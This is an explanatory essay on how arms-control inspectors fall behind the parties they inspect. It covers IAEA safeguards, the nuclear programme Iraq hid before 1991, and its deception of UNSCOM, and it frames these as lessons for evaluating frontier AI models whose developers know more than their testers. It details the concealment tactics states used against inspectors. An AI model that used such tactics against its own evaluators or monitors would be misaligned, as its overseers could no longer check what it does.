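# When Inspectors Lag Behind: Nuclear and Chemical Arms Control and the Lessons for AI

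## What does it mean for an inspector to lag behind?

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre south of Baghdad. They had access to four locations there, while Iraq began a nuclear weapons programme in some of the hundreds of buildings they never entered.

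An inspector, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI model, lags to the extent that its access, knowledge, instruments or staff trail what the inspected party can do or hide. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, describes this lag at Tuwaitha in Iraq, drawing on interviews with inspectors who later dismantled the country's nuclear programme. Tuwaitha was officially an inspected site, yet the inspectors knew far less about it than their hosts did. Some lag is normal, since whoever runs a site will know it better than a visitor. It becomes a problem when it is large enough to hide what the inspector came to rule out.

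### From declaration to conclusion

An inspection has five steps: declaration, visit, measurement, comparison and conclusion. The inspected state or company submits a declaration, its own account of its sites, materials and activities. Inspectors then visit places it lists, where they count items, weigh containers and take samples for the laboratory. They also check the seals and cameras they left on their last visit, which help show whether anyone has moved the material since. They compare the results with the declaration and with anything else they know. Finally, they conclude that the declaration is accurate, that it is not, or that they cannot tell.

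*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces this procedure to the early IAEA, founded in 1957, whose inspectors already checked states' declarations through visits and sampling. The agreements that followed the nuclear treaty of 1970 added explicit provisions for seals and cameras. The procedure is now routine and carried out on a large scale. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 verified seals.

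The declaration is the weak spot because the party under inspection writes it, and it largely determines where inspectors go and what they expect to find. Iraq's first nuclear declaration after the 1991 Gulf War was one page long and denied that the country had a nuclear programme. One of the veterans told PNNL that the IAEA rejected this because Iraq already had a declared programme on the agency's books. Inspectors kept returning with discrepancies, and by about 1997 the declaration had grown to several thousand pages. Inspectors with enough time and authority can thus make the inspected party revise its declaration each time it fails to match what they find.

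### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the inspected party has left nothing out. According to IAEA training slides, checking correctness supports the claim that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and checking completeness supports the claim that it has no undeclared material. Doing one check helps little with the other, as a small inventory shows.

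Suppose a factory declares 100 drums of a chemical, but ten hold water because the owner has sold the contents. An inspector who opens 20 drums at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. (The chance of missing them all is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or roughly 0.095.) Opening all 100 drums would be certain to reveal all ten.

Now suppose that all 100 drums hold what the owner declared, but the owner keeps another 40, undeclared, in a shed across town. Opening 20 of the declared drums, or even all 100, gives the inspector no chance of finding the other 40. More effort, better scales and a better laboratory all improve the check on correctness, but they don't help find the undeclared drums, because the inspector samples only from the owner's list.

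The check still gives some indication of completeness, because false accounts are hard to keep consistent. If a supplier's invoices show 140 drums delivered and the factory can account for only 100, inspectors can investigate the missing 40. They use the term "material balance" for this comparison of what a party received with what it used, destroyed or still holds. But the comparison works only if the inspector can get the invoices, and there are none if the owner makes the chemical in secret.

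The IAEA's actual results show the same separation. For 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, which are measures to check that nuclear material is not used for weapons. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 92 it concluded this only for the material they had declared. It was still evaluating whether 61 of those had undeclared material, and the other 31 had not brought into force the additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA was not accusing the 92 states of cheating, but it could not yet conclude that they had no undeclared material.

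A state's declaration can leave out a secret site, but it can also be incomplete about a site that inspectors know well, as Iraq's was about Tuwaitha. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets inspectors three aims in a state with full safeguards: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The agency concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance on any of these, and aims for credible assurance instead.

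### Three inspection regimes

How far inspectors can go in checking whether a state's declaration is complete depends on the agreement they work under. The IAEA inspects states with their consent. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. (The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states may offer facilities voluntarily.) The resulting agreements cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, and the IAEA interprets that to include material the state failed to declare.

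For a long time, inspectors' access was much narrower than this mandate. One former inspector told PNNL that governments in the 1980s assumed that a state which had signed the treaty would honour it, so inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. Since 1997, states have been able to adopt an additional protocol, under which they supply more information and open more places to inspectors. Inspectors can then enter a location within 24 hours, and in some cases at two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The protocol is optional, and by the IAEA's count 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force at the end of June 2025.

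The IAEA's safeguards staff is small for its task. IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) puts the department at around 870 people, about 275 of them inspectors. World Nuclear News counted 1,314 facilities and other locations under inspection in 2018, so there was very roughly one inspector for every five places.

The UN Special Commission in Iraq (UNSCOM) had its powers because Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687, the cease-fire resolution of April 1991, gave UNSCOM the job of ridding Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA with UNSCOM's support. The nuclear inspectors had to establish what Iraq had done, destroy, remove or render harmless whatever remained, and then monitor the country to make sure it did not start again. They could go anywhere at any time without notice, interview anyone, demand any document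 and use any technology they thought useful. A former member of the IAEA's Iraq team told PNNL that these were "dream conditions for verification" and that no state would ever grant such rights in an ordinary treaty.

UNSCOM had only three or four people when the IAEA prepared its first mission, and the IAEA's own Iraq team started with three. About 35 people flew in for the mission in mid-May 1991, including some whose job was to protect the others from unexploded bombs. Later teams combined the agency's inspectors with outside experts, many on loan from governments. The Security Council had set deadlines of 15 and 45 days, but the same veteran thought 15 years was more realistic.

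The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends international teams of inspectors to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997. The OPCW exists only to carry out this treaty, whereas the IAEA also promotes civilian nuclear energy. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007) explains that the treaty bans chemicals by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in a type and quantity consistent with that use. The drafters chose this wording because chemists keep discovering new toxic compounds, and a fixed list of banned ones would soon be out of date.

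Routine inspections, however, cover only certain sites. Members must declare their weapons stores and destruction plants and open them to regular visits, along with industrial plants selected using three lists, or Schedules, of toxic chemicals and precursors. Inspectors also visit some factories that make no listed chemical but could. Thränert and Tucker call the gap between the comprehensive ban and these limited inspections the main problem in verifying the treaty. A member that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection there at short notice, but in 2007 Thränert and Tucker were still urging governments to start doing so.

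### Four ways of lagging

An inspector may have no right to look. This was the main problem at Tuwaitha, where the safeguards agreement gave inspectors access to only four locations on the site. Inspectors may also have a legal right to look but be unable to use it. Field verification in Iran stopped in February 2026, as the IAEA Director General told the agency's board that June (IAEA, 2026), although the legal right to inspect remained.

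Inspectors may also see the evidence and fail to recognise it. Members of the first IAEA team in Iraq after the war visited and photographed a site called Tarmiya, and reported that it was a chemical plant unrelated to nuclear work. In Vienna, an American veteran of the wartime Manhattan Project studied the same photographs. He said the Iraqis were going to enrich uranium to about 5 percent in one building and to a higher level in the other, which was the typical arrangement at Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium for its first bombs. The inspectors told PNNL that a later Iraqi declaration proved him right.

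Even an inspector who knows exactly what to look for may lack an instrument that can detect it. Iraq had an innocent explanation for Tarmiya, and inspectors could not refute it with photographs alone. They cornered the Iraqi officials with a form of environmental sampling that was new to the agency at the time. Inspectors swiped surfaces, and laboratories analysed single particles from the swipes, finding traces of nuclear material that did not belong in the plant Iraq had described. The instruments still have limits. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) names 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support, including determining the age of uranium and plutonium in such samples. Age can help inspectors distinguish the residue of an old, admitted activity from that of a recent one.

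The remaining problem is deliberate concealment. Once Iraqi officials understood that inspectors could enter any site and demand any document, they gathered the most damaging papers and kept moving them. Inspectors caught up with some of the papers because a source inside Iraq leaked their location and the tip reached the team in time. The team already had the right to enter and knew what it was looking for, but it also needed to know where the papers were.

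Each kind of lag needs a different remedy. Only a political act, such as a treaty or a Security Council resolution, can give inspectors a right they lack. If they don't recognise what they are seeing, they need the help of people who have built it themselves, and if their instruments are too weak, they need research and laboratories. If a state is hiding something, they need surprise, interviews with those who did the work, and information from outside the declaration, including foreign intelligence. Only poor recognition and weak instruments are gaps in technical skill, so an inspectorate with excellent staff and equipment can still miss a programme at a site it has no right to enter.

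The former member of the Iraq team made much the same point when PNNL asked him about the charge that the IAEA had failed before 1991. He granted that open sources in the late 1980s showed clear signs of Iraqi interest in centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, and that a more alert agency could have asked about them. But he thought the agency would have found only part of the programme unless its rights had changed. He was defending his own employer, but the fact that only four locations among hundreds of buildings were open to inspectors is strong evidence for his view.

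Real cases also combine the four lags. Concealment takes little effort where another lag already exists, since a state has little need to disguise a building that inspectors may not enter. Fixing one lag can also expose another. Resolution 687 gave inspectors the right to enter any site in Iraq, but they then found equipment they could not at first identify, and officials had begun to move the files.

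The question now arises for AI because those who test a model may have weaker tools than the company that developed it. Frontier models are the most capable AI models in existence, whether released or kept inside the company. Inspectors depend on the developer for access to such a model and for much of what they know about its training. If they use another AI model as an inspector, it may be less capable than the model it judges. The possible remedies for this lag depend on how much of it comes from a lack of skill and how much from a lack of rights.

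## Why did nuclear inspectors miss Iraq's weapons programme before 1991?

Iraq is a good case for separating inspectors' skill from their rights of access, because they later walked through the buildings they had missed. Before the war, IAEA teams visited Tuwaitha twice a year. They had access to four locations there: a Soviet-built research reactor, a much smaller French one, a store for fresh fuel and a small laboratory for making fuel. Thorne (1992), who led one of the post-war missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas made up not much more than a quarter of the site, and that the agency had only years of press speculation about the rest.

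After Israeli aircraft destroyed a large French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq built an earth bank more than 30 metres high around the whole complex to stop low-flying attackers. One of the veterans PNNL interviewed pointed out that the bank also kept inspectors from knowing what went on behind it.

### What Iraq left out

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and bomb designers usually want more than 90 percent. Davis and Kay, who both served on the teams that uncovered the programme, date Iraq's first work on electromagnetic enrichment at Tuwaitha to 1982, alongside efforts on four other methods, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), the machines at Tuwaitha began enriching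 uranium in the spring of 1988 and had made about 640 grams, at an average of 7.2 percent uranium-235, by the end of 1990. The IAEA was visiting the site about every six months during this time.

Iraq then planned to produce on an industrial scale at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, where a Yugoslav firm began building under a contract signed in 1987. The plant was to have 90 machines, of which eight were in place when the war began. Iraqi builders were putting up a near-copy of the Tarmiya plant further north, at Ash Sharqat. Davis and Kay estimate that the whole programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

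The programme that inspectors missed was vast but still working badly, and experts disagree about how close it brought Iraq to a bomb. Davis and Kay thought that Tarmiya had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Albright, who also took part in the inspections, later studied the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized and found that the eight machines there ran at about 5 percent of their design output in their best month. He doubts that Tarmiya could have produced enough material for a first bomb before 1992 even on generous assumptions, and expects that it would have taken at least a year or two longer. His estimate deserves more weight because the early ones relied on design figures from Iraqi officials who were proud of their machines.

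Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 left out much of its nuclear programme. IAEA (1997), a report to the Security Council, notes that Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant for uranium concentrate. It omitted Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, along with two centrifuge sites, the plants that prepared uranium for enrichment, and the places where Iraq was designing the weapon. The declaration also omitted nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, Thorne reports. Iraq had imported some of it and extracted some from phosphate ore while making fertiliser.

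Inspectors missed one violation in a facility they did visit, so lack of access cannot explain it. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records the French governor telling the agency's board that Iraq had irradiated about 11 kilograms of uranium in a safeguarded facility and obtained 3 grams of plutonium. Davis and Kay explain that Iraqi staff had put uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium, and the German governor remarked that the agency might have exempted so small a quantity if Iraq had reported it.

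### The plan to divert the reactor fuel

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq turned to the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. The IAEA had a record of every fuel element. Albright describes a crash programme to divert the fuel, extract the uranium, enrich part of it further and build a bomb within six months. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the stock would have been enough for one or two weapons. The IAEA later established that Iraq was technically able to recover the uranium by January 1991. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995.

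According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, Iraq planned to take the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990 and have the metal ready by April 1991. The inspectors who came that November correctly found nothing missing. Coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991, when it was already months behind schedule. Iraqi staff moved the irradiated fuel to pits in farmland during the air raids, and the IAEA accounted for all the fuel after the war.

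An accurate inspection can still come too late. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) explains that the agency plans its visits around the goal of detecting a diversion of fresh bomb-usable material within one month, and of irradiated material within three. Yet by the agency's own estimate, a state that had prepared everything else could turn fresh material in compound form into bomb parts in one to three weeks. Cochran adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency has limited resources and member states resist. Inspectors visited Iraq twice a year, which left a gap of about six months, as long as its crash programme was supposed to take.

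### Why more checking would not have helped

Within a declared inventory, inspectors can calculate how likely they are to catch a cheat. Suppose a state declares N items and has falsified d of them, and the inspector checks n at random. Each falsified item escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. Take the hundred drums of the earlier example, ten of them filled with water. An inspector who opens 26 has a chance of 0.74^10, or about 5 percent, of missing all ten, and therefore a chance of about 95 percent of catching at least one. (The formula treats the ten escapes as independent. For an inspector who never opens the same drum twice, the exact figure is nearly 96 percent.)

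The same formula gives the sample size n that an inspector needs. If the inspector will tolerate a risk β of missing every falsified item, n is about N(1 − β^(1/d)). With a hundred items and a tolerated risk of 5 percent, the inspector must check 95 if a single item holds enough material to matter, but only 26 if a cheat would have to empty ten to get that much.

Like the drums in the shed across town, an undeclared building is not counted in N, so its chance of detection is zero whatever n is. Inspectors could have visited Tuwaitha every week and measured every fuel element in their four locations, and still not have inspected Building 80, where the enrichment machines stood.

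### An enrichment method from the 1940s

The machines in Building 80 were a modernised form of the calutron, which physicists at the University of California invented for the Manhattan Project. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two arrive at different points and can be collected separately. Each machine yields very little, so a plant needs many of them, with enormous magnets and a great deal of electricity.

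The United States used calutrons at Oak Ridge to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It abandoned them for that purpose once another process worked, and declassified much of the technology. After that, hardly anyone expected a new nuclear state to use them. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and blame national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts alike. Some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq was using calutrons even after inspectors began to uncover the evidence. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) observed that the nuclear powers had been watching the most advanced routes to a bomb while Iraq took the one most fully described in print. The writer had a 1958 book that explained the difficulties and how to overcome them.

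The method's age helped Iraq. Albright reports that Iraqi planners valued the open literature on it and the fact that export-control lists omitted its main equipment. Centrifuge parts could alert a supplier or customs office, whereas large pieces of iron and copper looked like ordinary industrial goods. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have raised suspicion.

According to the Middle East Policy Council, intelligence agencies had also assumed that they would spot such a plant because of its size and electricity use. Iraq buried the power lines to Tarmiya and gave the site no visible air defences, although the land around it was a military exclusion zone.

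Thorne objects to calling the calutron "obsolete". Computers and particle accelerators had been improving the relevant techniques for 46 years, and a state that wants only a few bombs may not care what each gram costs. The experts had in effect judged the calutron by the needs of a large and economical producer. The breakdowns in Albright's records show that the experts were right about how troublesome the machines would be, but Iraq was willing to put up with the trouble.

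### How Tarmiya gave itself away

Even the American analysts who examined Tarmiya during the war mistook it for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The coalition concluded that the site was important and destroyed it in large air raids without knowing what it was.

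The first IAEA team therefore found stripped and wrecked buildings when it arrived in May 1991. Iraq said the site had made transformers. Thorne records that the inspectors noticed a huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that story. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, told PNNL that it still came home describing Tarmiya as a chemical plant. The two recollections are compatible, since the team could have recognised that Iraq's explanation was wrong without having a better one.

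The Manhattan Project veteran who read the team's photographs in Vienna was almost certainly John Googin, whose name appears in PNNL's transcript as "Gugul". According to a profile from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where he spent nearly 50 years, he arrived in May 1944 as a junior chemist and helped review the Iraqi inspection photographs in 1991. The profile adds that missiles then destroyed the sites he had identified, which cannot be right, since the bombing came before the photographs. Googin and Jerry Nickels, a colleague from Oak Ridge who worked with him on the photographs, had the same pictures as everyone else, but Googin remembered what a working plant looked like.

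The photographs were only part of the evidence arriving at the time. While the first team was in Iraq, a defector left the country and said that he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Reconnaissance also showed Iraqis digging up large disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had gone. On 28 June the second team photographed a convoy of about a hundred trucks leaving a military compound. Perricos recalled that one picture showed a huge, circular, half-covered load. It was a calutron magnet, which a transformer factory would not need.

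Iraq's declaration of 7 July 1991 proved Googin right. In it, Iraq admitted that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment and had separated plutonium, but maintained that it had always complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board disagreed on 18 July, and Australia's governor on the board called Iraq's conduct the first and only deliberate violation in the treaty's history.

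### Did Iraq use inside knowledge of the IAEA?

The Middle East Policy Council's article reports that an Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid al-Saji, served as an IAEA inspector, and that Iraq gained a full understanding of the agency's procedures. It also reports that officials rehearsed answers to likely questions for days, then led visiting inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret buildings. Much of this comes from Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected.

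Hamza was in a position to know, but the article is not reliable on every point. It states that Iraq built nothing underground for fear of satellites, then quotes Kay, who lists underground facilities among Iraq's deceptions. Iraq also did not need a spy for most of what it did. Any host learns from experience when inspectors come, which rooms they enter and what they ask. To plan to take the reactor fuel just after an inspection, Iraq only had to know when inspections took place. Al-Saji's service may well have helped, but the evidence does not show that the programme would have failed without it.

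Kay's list of concealment methods includes disguised power supplies, buildings within buildings, reduced emissions, and twin plants made to look different from outside. These measures would mainly deceive satellites and other remote sensors. Iraq seems to have spent far more effort on hiding from foreign intelligence than on hiding from IAEA inspectors, for whom an escort and a fixed route were enough.

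### Weighing the explanations

Jacques Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, attributes the failure to inspectors' limited rights of access. In *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), he argues that with the wider access states began to grant after 1997, inspectors would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is persuasive for Tuwaitha but less so for Tarmiya, because a right to enter a site helps only when someone has a reason to name it for inspection.

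The IAEA's legal authority was also broader than its practice. Trevor Findlay, who has written a book on the agency's safeguards culture, notes in Pursuit (2022) that South Africa tried in the early 1970s to restrict safeguards to declared material. Other governments rejected this, because a state could then cheat by declaring less. Yet Davis and Kay, defending the IAEA in 1992, wrote that only declared material came under safeguards. Kay had been the agency's director of evaluation, so his narrow reading suggests that inspectors were limited at least partly by habit.

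The agency could also call for a special inspection when its ordinary information was not enough. Davis and Kay report that it had never done so, and that no treaty member had ever asked for one in Iraq or offered data that would have justified one. Using this power would have been difficult. At the board meeting of September 1991, after the Iraqi discoveries, Iraq's delegate taunted other governors for rejecting a resolution on South Africa because it mentioned special inspections. He had good reason to want to embarrass them, but their reluctance to use special inspections was real. Findlay notes that when the agency later requested one in North Korea, the government refused.

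Canada's governor told the same meeting that the concepts behind the safeguards agreements were not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately evaded them. This is a poor defence. Nobody doubted that Iraq was at fault, but safeguards are meant to detect cheating and have to be judged by how well they do so.

Findlay blames organisational culture. He says inspectors gradually came to check that declarations were correct but not whether they were complete. The agency did not train or encourage them to look for signs of undeclared work, and because no major violation was on record, all seemed well. Iraq drew no extra scrutiny even after the Israeli raid, press reports of nuclear smuggling and Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions.

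Findlay concedes that rules explain some of the failures he describes. Inspectors were not allowed to use press reports in their assessments, so even a more suspicious inspector would have had little information to use officially. Culture also doesn't explain why inspectors failed to consider calutrons, because intelligence agencies, whose job is to be suspicious, made the same mistake. It does explain why the IAEA did not use its existing powers and why nobody pressed Iraq about the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha.

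Davis and Kay think that before the war governments would not have offered the IAEA intelligence, and that the agency would probably have refused it because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Governments did not know about the calutrons either. In September 1991 the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* described a programme far larger and more sophisticated than Washington had first suspected. Governments did know something about the centrifuges. According to the Middle East Policy Council, British intelligence let through a shipment of magnets that it knew was for a nuclear programme, in order to learn which technical route Iraq was taking. A tip about such a shipment might have given the IAEA grounds for a special inspection, though probably not one at Tarmiya.

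Inspectors never got near the equipment they would have had to recognise before 1991, so a lack of technical skill did not cause the failure. It might well have mattered if they had seen the equipment. Davis and Kay describe the agency's safeguards staff as experts mainly in the civilian fuel cycle. Perricos recalled that when inspectors saw huge magnets at Tuwaitha after the war, their hosts called them physics experiments that had nothing to do with uranium.

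A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how limited access and limited expertise interact. Suppose that Tuwaitha had 300 buildings, six of which held incriminating equipment, and that inspectors could enter ten buildings at random on each of ten visits over five years. They would have had about an 87 percent chance of entering at least one of the six. If they recognised the equipment only one time in four, the chance of discovery would have fallen to about 40 percent. Iraq would certainly have moved equipment to hide it, but even mediocre inspectors would have had a fair chance of finding the programme if they could choose their own buildings. Inspectors as expert as Googin would have had almost no chance if they were confined to the same four locations.

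## How did Iraq mislead inspectors who could go anywhere?

After the Gulf War, inspectors could choose which buildings to enter, but Iraq still deceived them for four years. In January 1999, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it between 1991 and 1995, in a report circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). UNSCOM had to revise several positive conclusions it had reported in those years about Iraq's compliance, which it had reached mostly by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

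Some of those conclusions lasted only weeks or months. In April 1995, UNSCOM stated in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) that it had "essentially completed" its accounting of Iraq's banned missile programmes. In June, it said in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) that it was confident it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons. Then, in August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. By October, UNSCOM was telling the Council that it had to revise some of its own assessments (United Nations, 1995).

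### Declaring only part

UNSCOM later concluded that the deception began in April 1991, when a committee of senior officials, including the deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz, decided to declare only some of Iraq's weapons, mainly the least modern. The committee also decided to keep the means to make more and to hide the biological weapons programme altogether. Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational banned missiles. On 18 April it declared that it had no biological weapons, although by its own later account it had 157 biological bombs and 25 biological missile warheads at the time.

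When inspectors found something that a declaration had left out, Iraq would admit to it and announce that its account was now complete. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, observed that Iraq's declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq was telling inspectors what they already knew. When a declaration matched the inspectors' independent evidence, which would normally be reassuring, it could simply mean that Iraqi officials had worked out what the evidence was. Inspectors eventually stopped revealing everything they knew, which made it harder for Iraq to tailor its answers.

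Even the false declarations gave inspectors leads. Iraq said early on that only ten scientists had worked on its biological research. Inspectors noticed there were no middle managers between the top officials and the technical staff, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. Tucker reports that UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

### Destruction without witnesses

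In late June 1991 inspectors photographed the trucks carrying Iraq's calutrons, and the committee seems to have decided that Iraq was hiding too much. In July Iraq secretly destroyed a large part of what it had kept back, although the cease-fire resolution required international supervision of the destruction. It admitted this only in March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of remaining weapons. Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it to anyone.

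This badly weakened the material balance, because a missing item might be one that Iraq had destroyed or one that it was still hiding. For example, inspectors dug for missile engine parts at the sites Iraq named and found far fewer than the documents listed. Iraq then said it had dug up most of the missing parts in 1992 and melted them. When inspectors asked to see the metal, there was too little of it, and Iraq said it had thrown the rest into rivers.

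Iraq also planted evidence. In April 1992 it showed inspectors the remains of what it said were 45 chemical missile warheads. The inspectors counted 43 nose cones, close to the number claimed. Iraq later admitted that it had placed about 25 of them there to deceive the inspectors. Only 20 of the 45 warheads had been chemical, and the other 25 were biological warheads that Iraq was not yet ready to disclose.

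Old aerial photographs helped inspectors check such stories. Iraq maintained for years that it had destroyed its last banned missile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM studied images from that month, found that the launchers had not been destroyed then, and confronted Iraq in 1997. Iraq then changed the date to October 1991 without explaining why it had given the wrong one.

### Moving the evidence and watching the inspectors

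Iraq kept moving some equipment and papers. Before UNSCOM arrived, it removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant, then moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. A major in the Special Republican Guard hid missile-production equipment at a private villa from July 1991 until March 1992, so inspectors could have searched every weapons factory in Iraq without finding it.

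Staff at Al Atheer, a centre for developing nuclear weapons, had orders to prepare for inspections by removing evidence, sending papers to hiding places, altering the buildings, inventing cover stories and holding mock inspections. The orders were in a document that Iraq handed over in 1995, and UNSCOM recognised them as methods its own teams had been encountering.

All this worked better with advance warning. According to Tucker, Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones, listened to their radios and infiltrated UNSCOM's Baghdad office. He repeats a story from the German magazine Der Spiegel that when Kamel first met Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, in Jordan, he recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents and refused to talk in front of him. Inspectors also had to give Iraq 15 hours' notice before flying to a distant site, so that it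 could stand down its air defences. They would name a large block of airspace to disguise the target, but Iraq still learned roughly where they were going.

A run of surprise inspections after 1992 found nothing, which Tucker blames on Iraqi spying. He has some evidence for this, since someone had carefully swept several sites clean before teams arrived. But Iraq had already destroyed much of what the inspectors were looking for, so they might have found nothing even without the spying. They could not tell from an empty building alone which explanation was right.

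Iraq could also delay inspectors at the entrance. In July 1992 it kept a team out of the Agriculture Ministry for 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action. In March 1996 it kept another team waiting outside the Ministry of Irrigation for 18 hours, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman later conceded that any incriminating papers had probably gone. Iraq eventually let the inspectors in both times, so it had formally respected their right of access.

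### A weapons plant with a cover story

Factories were harder to move than papers, so Iraq claimed that its factories had civilian purposes. Its main biological weapons plant was Al Hakam, in the desert about 80 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Iraq declared it a civilian facility in May 1991 and later told inspectors that it made single-cell protein, an animal feed produced from microbes. Staff cleaned the site and its equipment before the first inspection in September. They showed the inspectors a fake laboratory and introduced an expert on single-cell protein as the director. He later admitted that he had not been working on any single-cell protein project at the time. The inspectors took several samples, and the one laboratory that tested them found no biological weapons agents.

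Several features of Al Hakam made the inspectors suspect that Iraq had planned it as the next stage of a weapons programme. *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, a later review by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that succeeded UNSCOM, lists air defences around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings, isolation, hurried construction and a weak economic case for making the feed. But the inspectors assumed that nobody could have produced dangerous microbes there, because the plant had so little equipment to contain them.

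The inspectors were applying the safety standards of their own countries, but Iraq had accepted risks to its workers that a Western laboratory would not. The inspectors were among the best specialists in the field, and UNMOVIC thinks their expertise was part of the problem, because they expected a more advanced programme than Iraq had. Nuclear experts had misjudged Iraq's calutrons in much the same way.

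Other parts of Al Hakam had more protection than the cover story could explain. The biological chapter of UNSCOM's April 1995 report, United Nations (1995), describes costly air filters on a building that was supposed to house farm animals. A potential supplier said that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories. Iraq denied it, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of that building, Iraq said it had lost that page. Iraq had also given a false destination on the paperwork for a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) that went to Al Hakam. These details made the official story hard to believe, but none proved that Iraq had made a weapon there. By April 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at the site, but they could only show current activity, and Iraq had made its biological agents there before the inspectors came.

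The foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah was even harder to judge, because its cover story was largely true. A foreign company had built it to make vaccine, and Iraq used it for weapons only briefly, with very few changes. Inspectors who visited from September 1991 saw that the plant could make biological agents, but they concluded that it was legitimate because nobody had altered its original design. They took no samples there before 1995.

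### The growth-media balance

Purchasing records did more to expose the biological programme than anything inspectors saw at these sites. Growing bacteria requires growth media, which are mixtures of nutrients. In late 1994 UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that an Iraqi state import agency had bought about 39 tonnes of media in 1988. Iraq said the media were for diagnosing hospital patients and that someone had ordered far too much by mistake.

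UNSCOM could test this with a simple balance:

missing media = imports − stocks found − plausible civilian use

Imports were 39 tonnes and inspectors had found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17. Iraq's own declarations put the use of all such media in its hospitals at less than 200 kilograms a year. Seven years of that, from 1988 to 1994, comes to at most 1.4 tonnes, so at least 15.6 tonnes had no civilian explanation. (This is generous to Iraq, because the health ministry was buying its own small supplies throughout the period.)

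The result was robust because the gap was much larger than any likely error. To consume the missing 17 tonnes of media in seven years, Iraqi hospitals would have had to use about 12 times as much as Iraq declared. At the declared rate, the missing media would have lasted 85 years, but the manufacturers guaranteed it for only four or five. Iraq also could not easily dispute the inputs, because the companies that sold the media had provided the import figure, the inspectors had counted the stocks, and Iraq had supplied the figure for hospital use.

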